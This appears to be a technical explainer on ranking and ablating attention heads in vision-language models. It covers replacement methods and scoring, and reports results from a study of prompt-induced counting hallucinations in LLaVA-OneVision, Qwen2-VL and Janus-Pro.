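# Grouped Attention-Head Ablation in Multimodal Transformers: How Many Heads to Remove, and When Removal Damages General Generation

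## Attention heads in multimodal models and what removing one means

Attention-head ablation is a way to find out what the parts of a transformer do. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models, and an attention head is one of the small parallel units in each layer that copy information from one position in the input to another. To ablate a head, a researcher runs the trained model but overwrites that head's output, then checks whether the model's answers change. Grouped ablation does this to several heads in the same run. Researchers usually disable each head alone first, rank the heads by their effect, and then disable the top few together.

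Multimodal transformers take other kinds of input besides text. A vision-language model takes a picture and a written prompt and produces a written answer. The running example comes from *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which opens with an image of three waterlilies. The model answers correctly when asked how many waterlilies there are, but when the prompt is "Describe the four waterlilies", it describes four. The paper calls this prompt-induced hallucination (PIH), in which the model describes what the prompt falsely states although the image shows otherwise. Since the model can count these flowers, poor counting is an unlikely explanation. The number in the prompt must be reaching the answer by some route inside the network, and head ablation is a way to look for that route.

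### From picture to tokens

*Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design as a visual encoder followed by a connector and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). The connector, often a two-layer network, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives one sequence of tokens, some representing pieces of the image and the rest representing words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time.

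The waterlily study uses three models of about seven billion parameters, which vary this design very little. *LLaVA-OneVision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) joins the SigLIP encoder to the language model Qwen2 through a two-layer connector. SigLIP produces 729 tokens for each crop of 384 × 384 pixels, and a high-resolution image needs several crops. Qwen2-VL also uses Qwen2, but with a different encoder and a connector that merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token. An image of 224 × 224 pixels therefore starts as 256 patches and becomes 64 tokens, or 66 with the markers that open and close the image. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines SigLIP with a language model from DeepSeek. It can also generate images, using a separate encoder that plays no part in describing them.

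The waterlily picture may take up several hundred positions in the sequence, while the prompt takes up around ten, and the false number is a single word in the prompt. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of these designs, describes the image features in the LLaVA family as prefix tokens, meaning they come before the text. The language model's causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so information can pass from the image tokens to the words in the prompt but not in the other direction.

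*LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) still uses this design, with a two-layer connector between a new encoder and a newer language model, Qwen3-8B. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts LLaVA-OneVision with LLaMA-3.2, where the image does not join the token sequence but enters through special cross-attention layers placed throughout the language model. Results about heads in single-sequence models may not carry over to models with cross-attention layers like these.

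### What one head computes

The language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. In the notation of Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, lightly simplified, let $Z$ be the table of vectors that enters a layer, one row for each token. Head $i$ multiplies $Z$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token:

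$$Q_i = ZW_i^Q, \qquad K_i = ZW_i^K, \qquad V_i = ZW_i^V$$

and its output is

$$\text{head}_i(Z) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_iK_i^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_i .$$

The product $Q_iK_i^\top$ scores every pair of positions by how well the query at one matches the key at the other. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of each key vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the causal mask sets the weights on later positions to zero. The head's output at each position is therefore a weighted average of the values at that position and earlier ones.

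Take the moment when the model is about to write the number of waterlilies. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the prompt token "four" brings information about that word to the place where the answer is forming. A head that spreads its weight over the image tokens brings information about the picture. Both can happen in the same layer at the same time. (These are idealised heads. Real ones seldom have attention patterns this easy to interpret.)

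A layer runs $H$ heads side by side, places their outputs end to end, and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, the output projection $W^O$. Cutting $W^O$ into $H$ blocks of rows, one for each head, gives an equivalent sum:

$$\text{Concat}(\text{head}_1,\ldots,\text{head}_H)\,W^O = \sum_{i=1}^{H}\text{head}_i(Z)\,W_i^O .$$

The blog post *Transformer Circuits*, a review of an Anthropic paper on the mathematics of attention, presents this as the more intuitive of the two forms because it treats heads as independent operations. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that each layer of the 7B model has 28 heads of size 128. Together, a layer's heads produce 3,584 numbers per token, which is also the width of the vectors that pass through the model. Each block $W_i^O$ maps one head's 128 numbers to a vector of 3,584 numbers.

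The layer then adds this sum to what came in, and the MLP does likewise:

$$\hat{Z} = Z + \sum_{i=1}^{H}\text{head}_i(Z)\,W_i^O, \qquad Z^{\text{next}} = \hat{Z} + \text{MLP}(\hat{Z}) .$$

(The formulas leave out a rescaling step that Qwen2 applies before each module.) Every head in every layer adds a vector to the running total at each token position, which researchers call the residual stream.

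### Disabling a head

Because contributions add up, taking one out is simple arithmetic. Suppose the researcher replaces the output of head $i$ with some fixed table $R_i$. The stream after the attention module becomes

$$\hat{Z}_{\text{ablated}} = \hat{Z} + \bigl(R_i - \text{head}_i(Z)\bigr)W_i^O .$$

Zero ablation sets $R_i$ to zeros, so the term only subtracts the head's contribution. This is the main method Yang and colleagues use in their work on hallucination. Mean ablation sets $R_i$ to an average of the head's own outputs, which the waterlily study takes over the token positions of the current input. Many papers call either method "knockout". Both methods leave the head's weights in the model and involve no retraining, so the original behaviour returns when the researcher removes the override.

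The formula also shows which parts of the model an ablation leaves unchanged. In a single forward pass (one run from the input to a prediction of the next token), all earlier layers compute exactly what they did before. So do the other heads in the same layer, since they all take $Z$ as input and none takes another's output. The MLP of that layer and every component after it keep their original weights but receive altered input, so the measured effect of the ablation includes their responses to that input. In a long answer, the change can also reach the earlier layers. If the model writes "three" where it would have written "four", every layer processes the new word from then on.

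The waterlily study ablates heads rather than MLPs because earlier work links heads to copying and tracking context, and MLPs to stored facts. In their hallucination study, Yang and colleagues compared the two directly. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 photographs, then zeroed each attention module and each MLP in turn and measured how far the probability of the hallucinated words fell. Zeroing the attention modules had the larger effect, although they have only half as many parameters as the MLPs. This result supports the choice of heads but does not settle it, because the test concerned objects that the model invented unprompted, which is a different error from accepting a false number.

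The single-head effect is the change in a chosen measure when one head alone is ablated. If $s(M)$ is the model's score on that measure and $M \setminus h$ is the same model with head $h$ disabled, then

$$E(h) = s(M \setminus h) - s(M) .$$

In the waterlily example, $s$ could be the share of test images for which the answer contains the true count, though researchers also use other scores. The definition applies to a set of heads as well as to a single head.

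### How many heads a model has

A language model's total number of heads is its layer count times the heads per layer. Qwen2-7B, the language model inside both LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, has 28 layers with 28 heads each. Chen and colleagues list 30 layers with 32 heads each for Janus-Pro-7B. LLaVA-1.5-7B has slightly more heads.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Ten heads as a share |
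|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 28 | 784 | 1.3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 30 | 32 | 960 | 1.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.0% |

Ten heads are therefore about 1 per cent of the language model's heads. These totals exclude the vision encoder's attention heads. Ten heads would be about 0.2 per cent of the heads in Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, and 2.6 per cent of those in the small Janus-Pro-1B, so the number of heads removed is not directly comparable across models.

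The one per cent of heads removed may also be concentrated in one layer. Researchers label heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so L0H3 is head 3 in the first layer. Of the ten heads that rank highest for prompt-induced hallucination in LLaVA-OneVision, seven are in the first layer. Removing all ten disables a quarter of that layer's heads, and every later layer works from the first layer's output.

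### Heads that share keys and values

In the head formula above, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2 instead uses grouped-query attention, which affects what counts as one head. This method divides a layer's query heads into groups, and the heads in each group share one key head and one value head. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *GQA* to speed up text generation. For each new token, a model must reload the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes up much of the running time. In their tests on a large T5 model, eight groups scored 47.1 on average against 47.2 for ordinary attention, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. *HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as the predominant choice in modern language models.

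If $g(h)$ is the group to which query head $h$ belongs, the formula for a head becomes

$$\text{head}_h(Z) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_hK_{g(h)}^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_{g(h)} .$$

Qwen2-7B has 28 query heads and four key/value heads in each layer, so seven query heads share each key/value head. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) reports the same layout for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B and assigns query heads to groups in consecutive order. On that numbering, heads 0 to 6 form the first group, so L0H3 and L0H6, the two top-ranked heads in both of the Qwen2-based models, would belong to the same group.

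Ablating L0H3 overwrites that query head's output after the head has averaged the values. The other six heads in the group still use the shared keys and values, each with its own queries and its own block of $W^O$. It therefore makes sense to count ablations by query head. Zeroing a shared value head would zero the outputs of all seven query heads in the group, a quarter of the layer, so reporting it as the removal of one head would be misleading.

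### From one head to a group

Group size, written $m$, is the number of top-ranked heads that a researcher ablates together. Ranking 784 heads individually requires 784 ablations, which is feasible, but testing every group of ten would require more than $10^{22}$. Choosing groups from this ranking assumes that heads that matter individually also work well as a group. This assumption has some support within one layer, where the heads' contributions to the stream add exactly, but not across the MLPs and later layers, whose responses to the altered stream are not additive.

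Anyone using the method first has to choose the group size $m$. If the group is too small, other heads may still carry "four" into the answer. But a larger group can also do worse. In the waterlily study, removing ten heads worked best in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro, but in Qwen2-VL removing three worked best and removing ten gave almost no benefit.

The second is how to notice when removal has begun to cause general damage, meaning a loss of fluency, of instruction following, or of accuracy on inputs unrelated to the targeted behaviour. This is a risk because a single head often influences several behaviours, as Yang and colleagues point out in the hallucination study. A score that counts only corrected answers will not reveal this damage. If an ablated model stops changing "four" to "three", the score is equally low whether the prompt's number is reaching the answer by another route or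 the model can no longer write a sentence about waterlilies.

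## Ranking heads by removing them one at a time

Grouped ablation starts from a list of heads in order of importance. The usual way to make that list is a loop:

1. Collect samples on which the model shows the behaviour.
2. Disable one head, keep all the others, and run the model on every sample.
3. Score the change against the unmodified model, then restore the head.
4. Repeat for every head in the language model and sort the heads by score.

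*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method to Michel and colleagues' 2019 tests on BERT, an early language model with 144 heads. Most of those heads turned out to contribute little.

For the first step, *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* uses CountBench, a set of 491 captioned images. The researchers asked each model how many objects an image contained and kept only the images it counted correctly. They then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the image contained. Without this filter, an ablation could stop a model from copying the number in the prompt and go unnoticed because the model couldn't count the objects anyway.

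The second step is easy to get wrong in code. In common software, the attention module returns its output after the projection $W^O$ has mixed the heads. Overwriting a head-sized slice of that output (128 of 3,584 numbers in Qwen2-7B) therefore removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing implementation and compared it with the correct version, which zeroes a slice of the projection's input. On GPT-2 small, with a synthetic word-copying task, the two sets of head effects correlated at 0.057, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) also zeroes a slice of the projection's input. It computes the slice width from that input's width and the number of heads, so the same code works for grouped-query models.

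### The cost for a 7B model

The loop takes one evaluation per head, and the number of forward passes in each evaluation depends on the score. If the score is just the probability of a known text, one pass per sample is enough, because a causal model computes a probability for every word of a fixed text at once. Scoring all 784 heads of Qwen2-7B this way on 500 samples would take 392,000 passes.

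A score that depends on what the model writes takes more computation. Each answer needs one pass for the image and prompt, then a much smaller pass for each further token. The waterlily study allows answers of up to 75 tokens. At that length, 500 samples and 784 heads require about 29 million passes, nearly all of them for a single token. This is still feasible, as all the experiments in the study, on three models, took 200 to 300 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Larger models are harder to test because they have more heads and each pass takes more computation. For Qwen2-72B, with 5,120 heads and about ten times the parameters, the same loop would take about 60 times as much computation.

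A single loop measures every head while all the others still work. A greedy search instead removes the top head, runs the whole loop again on what remains, and continues until it has enough heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, compared the two on a model with 1,024 heads. Picking five heads greedily took 5,120 evaluations, and zeroing them cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 55.4 points. The top five from a single loop cut it by 47.9 points. On a test of whether the model would swear, the gap was wider, at 87.5 points against 59.9. The single loop is therefore a reasonable shortcut, though it can miss heads that matter only once others have gone. (Bair and colleagues also learn rankings from as few as 100 removals of random groups.)

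### What to put in the head's place

The value that replaces a head's output affects the ranking. Let $\text{head}_i(x)_t$ be the output of head $i$ at position $t$ for input $x$, and $R_{i,t}$ the replacement. Four common choices are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & R_{i,t} = 0\\
\text{mean over positions:}\quad & R_{i,t} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\text{head}_i(x)_s\\
\text{mean over a dataset } D\text{:}\quad & R_{i,t} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x'\in D}\text{head}_i(x')_t\\
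\text{resampling:}\quad & R_{i,t} = \text{head}_i(x')_t,\quad x' \text{ drawn at random from } D
\end{aligned}
$$

where $T$ is the number of positions in the input.

Zero ablation also removes any constant part of the head's output, which the later layers received throughout training and may depend on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and has no reason to be neutral. If a head's output stays near zero, ablation removes only its information, but if the output has a large constant part, ablation also shifts the residual stream to values the later layers did not receive in training.

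Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset, which keeps the constant part of the output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits each output into a reference mean and a variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The mean can still be an abnormal output. If a head produces one of two very different vectors depending on the input, it never produces their average. The mean also depends on the choice of dataset, and positions do not line up across inputs with different numbers of image tokens. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because the mean versions tested often failed to separate one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as a sign that the model needs the group when nothing replaces it.

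Resampling replaces a head's output with the one it produced for a different input. If that input is a picture of seven cats, the head's output may now encode "seven" while the rest of the model encodes waterlilies. This false information can make the answer wrong even if the model didn't need the head's original information.

The waterlily study replaces a head's output with its mean over all positions in the same input, which behaves differently from the dataset mean. Suppose the image takes up 729 positions and the prompt 15. Because of the causal mask, only the last few of the 744 terms in the average can contain anything about the false "four", so the prompt's number is diluted to a per cent or two. The replacement is almost entirely an average of what the head computes over the image, and it keeps a rough summary of the image. This suits the purpose, but the head still carries some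 information about the input.

According to the study, this replacement preserves the head's overall activation magnitude. That holds only if the head's outputs at different positions point in similar directions, since averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. The implementation also has to keep the mean from the prompt. To save time, models usually process only the newest token once the answer has begun, and the mean over a single position is the head's own output. Recomputing the mean at each step would therefore make the ablation do nothing from the second token of the answer on.

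### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm from replacing a component's output into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from what the replacement adds, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or combine signals that never occur together. Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so they look for the replacement that causes the least spoofing.

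Their answer is to learn it. Write $M_i(x, a)$ for the model's prediction on input $x$ when a constant vector $a$ replaces the output of component $i$. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M_i(x,a),\,M(x)\bigr),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction lies from that of the original model $M$. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less harm. The proof is short: a random replacement gives an average of the losses from many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Zero ablation, the dataset mean and resampling are all independent of the input, so any harm they do beyond the optimal constant must be spoofing. (The mean over positions falls outside the proof because it depends on the input.)

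Li and Janson then measured that excess in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". Their baseline was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This usually causes little spoofing, since the two inputs share nearly all their words.

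| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resampling | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over dataset | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much harm as replacement with the optimal constant, so nearly all of its measured effect was spoofing. Its ranking was also the furthest from the one produced by counterfactual ablation. This is fairly strong evidence against using zero ablation to measure how much a head matters, although it comes from one small text model and one task, and counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard.

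Optimal ablation has seen less use in head rankings, probably in part because it takes so much compute. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each constant at the dataset mean and trains it for up to 1,000 steps on batches of 20. Doing this for 784 heads could take almost 16 million sample passes, each including a backward pass. In hallucination studies, the method also works against the correction that the researcher hopes to see, because it chooses the constant that best preserves the original model's predictions, including the wrong ones. A head whose removal still changed "four" to "three" would therefore be a very convincing candidate for causing the hallucination.

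### Flip rate and probability drop

The flip rate is the simplest score for prompt-induced hallucination. If $a(x)$ is the number in the model's answer and $a_{\setminus h}(x)$ the number after ablating head $h$, then

$$F(h) = \frac{\bigl|\{x : a(x) = \text{prompted},\; a_{\setminus h}(x) = \text{true}\}\bigr|}{\bigl|\{x : a(x) = \text{prompted}\}\bigr|}.$$

The waterlily study takes the first number in each answer, skipping negated phrases such as "there are not eight waterlilies". It does not fully specify the denominator of its flip rate. The rate is presumably a share of the answers that started out wrong, as in the formula here, because the best single head in LLaVA-OneVision flips 49.0 per cent of samples, although only 42.6 per cent of all answers originally repeated the prompted number. It would then miss any answer that was right before the ablation and wrong after it.

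The flip rate measures the behaviour directly and needs no access to probabilities, but it is coarse. A head whose removal lowers the probability of "four" from 95 to 60 per cent scores zero if "four" remains the answer. Huang shows the same weakness in accuracy scores. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying items right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. It got none of the arithmetic items right, so no ablation could lower its score. The log-probability of the correct answer still changed in both cases.

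Yang and colleagues score heads by probability instead, with the measure from their comparison of attention modules and MLPs. For a single head $h$, it is the average fall in the probability of the hallucinated words:

$$I_{\text{hall}}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{hallucinated}}\Bigl[P_M(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - P_{M\setminus h}(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\Bigr].$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ the prompt, $y_t$ the word at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ everything the model wrote before it, and $n$ the number of hallucinated words. The text stays fixed, so each term compares the two models at the same point in the same sentence.

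### Subtracting the effect on correct words

This plain score has a serious flaw: it is high for any head whose removal hurts the model. A ruined model gives a low probability to "four", but also to "three", "waterlilies" and every other sensible word. Yang and colleagues correct for this by computing the same quantity for objects that really are in the picture and subtracting it:

$$I_{\text{contrastive}}(h) = I_{\text{hall}}(h) - I_{\text{non-hall}}(h).$$

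Suppose that zeroing head A lowers the probability of hallucinated objects by 0.010 and of real ones by 0.011, while zeroing head B lowers the probability of hallucinated objects by 0.006 and raises that of real ones by 0.002. Head A ranks first on the plain score. Head B ranks first on the contrastive score, with 0.008 against −0.001 for A, because B favours hallucinated objects while A helps the model name objects in general. These numbers are invented, but the contrastive scores in LLaVA-1.5-7B do lie roughly between −0.01 and 0.01.

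The correction made a large difference. Yang and colleagues took the top 20 heads from each ranking, applied the same intervention to both sets, and had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs. Without any intervention, 51.8 per cent of the descriptions mentioned at least one object that was not in the photograph. Intervening on the heads from the plain ranking lowered this to 41.8 per cent, and intervening on those from the contrastive ranking lowered it to 29.6 per cent.

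The intervention in this test was milder than removal. At each word, it switched off a head's attention to text only if that attention exceeded a threshold. Both rankings were tested this way, so the comparison between them is fair, but the figures do not show what would happen if all 20 heads were removed completely. The test also made only one comparison, on one model.

Other work has found heads like A. Bair and colleagues identified a few "universal heads" that turned up for many tasks, mostly in the first two layers, and filtered them out of their task rankings. Zeroing head 29 in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its maths scores by 81.3 points, its coding scores by 63.4 and its general language scores by 37.9. The model kept repeating one sentence of its reasoning, or answered every coding question with the same function. A plain ranking for almost any behaviour would place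 this head near the top.

Huang found a milder case in GPT-2 small, where zeroing the top five copying heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 per head. About two thirds of that drop also appeared on unrelated arithmetic questions. The remaining third was not clearly larger than it was for random heads, and it shrank when Huang repeated the test with more data.

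The flip rate partly avoids this problem, because it counts a sample only if the model outputs the correct number, which a badly damaged model rarely does. It does not detect smaller losses elsewhere. One of the universal heads in Qwen2.5-7B is L0H3, the same label as the top-ranked hallucination head in both Qwen2-based vision models. Zeroing it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's maths and coding scores by about 40 points each. The shared label may be a coincidence, since the models and replacement values differ, but it is still a reason to test a top-ranked head on unrelated tasks before calling it a hallucination head.

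### How stable the rankings are

Yang and colleagues tested how much their head ranking depends on the number of samples, the ablation method, and the use of probabilities or log-probabilities. They compared rankings using the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings agree completely. The correlation was 0.93 between head scores from 500 samples and those from 1,000, and they concluded that 500 samples are enough. It was 0.96 between zero and mean ablation, and 0.89 between probabilities and log-probabilities.

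The first of these figures probably overstates how reliable the ranking is. The 500 samples were likely part of the 1,000, in which case the two rankings share half their data and much of their noise. Under a simple model with independent noise in each half, a correlation of 0.93 between a half and the whole corresponds to only about 0.73 between two separate halves. Huang compared separate halves of 100 samples each and got 0.974 across all 144 heads, but those samples were synthetic word lists, which vary much less than photographs.

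The 0.96 agreement between zero and mean ablation seems to conflict with the results of Li and Janson, where zero ablation ranked components quite differently from the better methods. The subtraction in the contrastive score may explain the difference. If an unnatural replacement harms correct and hallucinated words about equally, the subtraction cancels most of that harm, and the agreement may not extend to scores without it. Neither comparison includes the mean over positions, which the waterlily study relies on.

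A correlation over all heads can also hide an unstable order near the cut-off. The published flip rates for Qwen2-VL all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 383, which suggests a sample of that size. The heads ranked fourth to tenth range from 31 flips down to 21, and several neighbours are one or two flips apart. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the top three heads are secure, but new images could easily change the order below them and the choice of heads in a group of ten. Different search methods also disagree about the top heads. The rankings that Bair and colleagues learned from random groups recovered only a third to a half of the top five heads found by removing heads one at a time, partly because two heads accounted for most of the effect and the rest were close to interchangeable.

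### Rankings that ablate nothing

Ranking heads by ablation takes hundreds of runs, and the method that needs the least computation is instead to add up how much attention each head gives to image tokens and how much to text. Yang and colleagues found that their hallucination heads gave text 4.75 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.35 times for the heads at the other end of the ranking. But they warn against selecting heads this way. Head 4 in layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B also attends heavily to text and has no influence on hallucination, perhaps because it keeps the language fluent. The top-ranked heads in the waterlily study share no attention pattern. The one in LLaVA-OneVision attends to nearby text, the one in Janus-Pro mostly to the image, and the one in Qwen2-VL to both. Attention weights also leave out the values that a head passes on, so a head can attend strongly to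 the image and contribute almost nothing.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, use the head's output instead. They run the model with and without the image and take the distance between the two outputs of head $i$ in layer $l$:

$$\text{VHD}_{l,i} = \bigl\lVert A_{l,i}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_V, x_T) - A_{l,i}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_T)\bigr\rVert_2 ,$$

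where $x_V$ is the image and $x_T$ the text. This reverses the logic of ablation, since it removes part of the input and observes the head. Only a few heads react strongly. Some of those react because their output surges when the image disappears, so the method discards heads that have both an unusually high divergence and an unusually large output without the image. It needs no labels and makes a new selection for every picture.

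He and colleagues also have a different purpose, which is to find heads that use the image. They double the output of the upper half of heads in selected layers, which reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 descriptions with an invented object from 49.7 to 33.3 per cent. A low divergence does not identify the heads that cause a hallucination, because it is equally low for a head that copies the false number and for one that handles punctuation.

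Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, in *Head Pursuit*, rank heads by the words they push the model towards. Every word in the vocabulary has a direction in the residual stream, and moving the final stream along it makes that word more likely. The researcher lists words for a concept, such as numbers or colours, and records what a head adds to the stream across $n$ samples. An algorithm then picks the word whose direction $D_j$ best matches the part still unexplained, $r_s$ for sample $s$:

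$$p = \arg\max_j \sum_{s=1}^{n} \bigl|D_j \cdot r_s\bigr| .$$

It refits all the directions picked so far, subtracts the result, and repeats, typically 50 times. The head's score is the share of the variance in its output that these words explain.

To check the ranking, Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, reversing the 16 heads that ranked highest for handwritten digits cut the model's accuracy on digits to 28 per cent of its usual level. Reversing 16 heads chosen for satellite images left accuracy on digits unchanged. The ranking therefore finds heads that specialise in a particular subject, though reversing a head is harsher than removing it because it subtracts the head's contribution twice instead of once.

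In the waterlilies example, ranking heads by the number words they write would not separate heads that bring in "four" from the prompt and heads that bring in "three" from the picture. It would also tend to miss heads that act early. The top hallucination head in each of the three models is in the first layer, so much of its effect probably reaches the answer through later heads and MLPs, and its own output need not resemble a number word. Ablation scores include these indirect effects, so a ranking that takes less compute can shorten the list of heads to test but cannot replace ablation.

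## Removing the top 1, 3, 5 and 10 heads in three vision-language models

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, the source of the waterlily example, ranks the heads of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B by flip rate, then disables the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 heads together. The result in Qwen2-VL is very different from the results in the other two models.

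### The counting test

The false prompts overstate the count by one to five and use only the CountBench images that a model counts correctly when asked a neutral question. The full set has 3,437 image-prompt pairs, with seven prompts for each of the 491 images.

This filter removes more images at some object counts than at others. Qwen2-VL was right on about 91 per cent of the images with two objects and 52 per cent of those with seven. The other two models were also right on about half of the images with seven objects, so these images contribute relatively little to the results.

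The models also repeated the false number more often when there were more objects. With two or three objects, they often gave the true count despite the prompt. From about four objects on, they mostly repeated the number in the prompt. On the neutral question, the probability of the true count fell as the number of objects rose, and the neighbouring numbers became more likely. When a model gives seven and eight similar probabilities, a prompt that mentions eight can more easily change its answer.

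The models also accepted absurd numbers, so uncertainty between neighbouring numbers can't be the whole explanation. In a further test, the researchers overstated the count in the prompt by 10, 20 and 50. Qwen2-VL described a picture of two wine glasses as showing 52, and added that they stood in 13 rows and 4 columns. With overstatements this large, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro nearly always followed the prompt when there were more than about four objects, while LLaVA-OneVision still gave the true count in some cases.

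The scoring rule takes the first number that is not negated and ignores the rest of the description. When LLaVA-OneVision described five cars "arranged in a two-by-three grid", which would hold six, the rule recorded five. An answer with no number is scored as matching neither the prompt nor the image. Such answers occur in the unmodified models and matter for Qwen2-VL's result with ten heads removed.

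### Flip rates for single heads and for groups

With mean ablation over token positions, the ten highest single-head flip rates in each model, in per cent, were as follows.

| Rank | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0H3: 48.99 | L0H3: 38.90 | L0H20: 31.18 |
| 2 | L0H6: 37.92 | L0H6: 26.89 | L1H7: 27.96 |
| 3 | L0H26: 30.20 | L11H15: 16.71 | L14H27: 17.74 |
| 4 | L11H15: 27.85 | L0H11: 8.09 | L12H9: 17.47 |
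| 5 | L0H23: 27.52 | L15H8: 7.57 | L11H18: 15.59 |
| 6 | L0H24: 21.48 | L14H13: 7.05 | L13H2: 13.98 |
| 7 | L0H15: 20.81 | L0H10: 6.79 | L0H24: 13.44 |
| 8 | L14H9: 17.79 | L7H3: 6.53 | L14H28: 13.17 |
| 9 | L0H11: 16.78 | L0H24: 6.01 | L8H11: 12.90 |
| 10 | L17H22: 15.10 | L8H13: 5.48 | L8H3: 12.63 |

In LLaVA-OneVision, disabling one head out of 784 corrected almost half of the hallucinations. The correction rate falls faster down the ranking in Qwen2-VL, where the tenth head has 14 per cent of the effect of the first, than in Janus-Pro, where it has 40 per cent. In Qwen2-VL the rate halves between the third head and the fourth, so the ranking alone gives some reason to stop at three heads there, but it gives no obvious place to stop in Janus-Pro.

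The researchers then disabled the top $m$ heads in the same run, with these flip rates in per cent:

| Model | $m=1$ | $m=3$ | $m=5$ | $m=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 31.18 | 65.06 | 73.19 | 77.91 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 48.99 | 72.35 | 73.68 | 83.08 |
| Qwen2-VL | 38.90 | 67.14 | 66.86 | 3.43 |

Removing the top three heads gives most of the benefit, reaching 84 per cent of the best result in Janus-Pro and 87 per cent in LLaVA-OneVision. The later gains are uneven. In LLaVA-OneVision, going from three heads to five added only 1.3 percentage points, but going from five to ten added 9.4. Stopping the tests at five because the curve looked flat would have missed this larger gain.

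The researchers tuned $m$ for each model by choosing the size with the highest flip rate, which was ten heads for Janus-Pro and LLaVA-OneVision and three for Qwen2-VL. Ten was the largest size they tried, so the best size for the first two models may be larger. Those models could also collapse at 12 or 20 heads, as Qwen2-VL does by ten. In Qwen2-VL, the flip rate for three heads was only 0.28 points higher than for five, which is too small a difference to mean anything, but three is still the sensible choice because it removes less of the model.

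The researchers looked for side effects only afterwards, at the chosen sizes.

### Correct and incorrect answers at the chosen sizes

Besides reporting flip rates, the study sorts all answers to overstated prompts by whether they were correct and whether they gave the number as a digit or a word. Summing its figures gives the following percentages before and after ablation.

| Model and heads removed | Correct | Wrong, as a digit | Wrong, as a word |
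|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro, 10 | 31.15 → 74.03 | 43.45 → 2.67 | 25.40 → 23.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 10 | 46.81 → 84.46 | 7.57 → 0.25 | 45.62 → 15.29 |
| Qwen2-VL, 3 | 38.45 → 78.53 | 28.44 → 4.53 | 33.11 → 16.94 |

Wrong answers fell by 62 per cent in Janus-Pro, 71 per cent in LLaVA-OneVision and 65 per cent in Qwen2-VL. The abstract, which is the same in the January 2026 preprint and the July ACL version, reports that hallucinations fell by at least 40 per cent. These are large effects for changing at most about 1 per cent of the heads without retraining.

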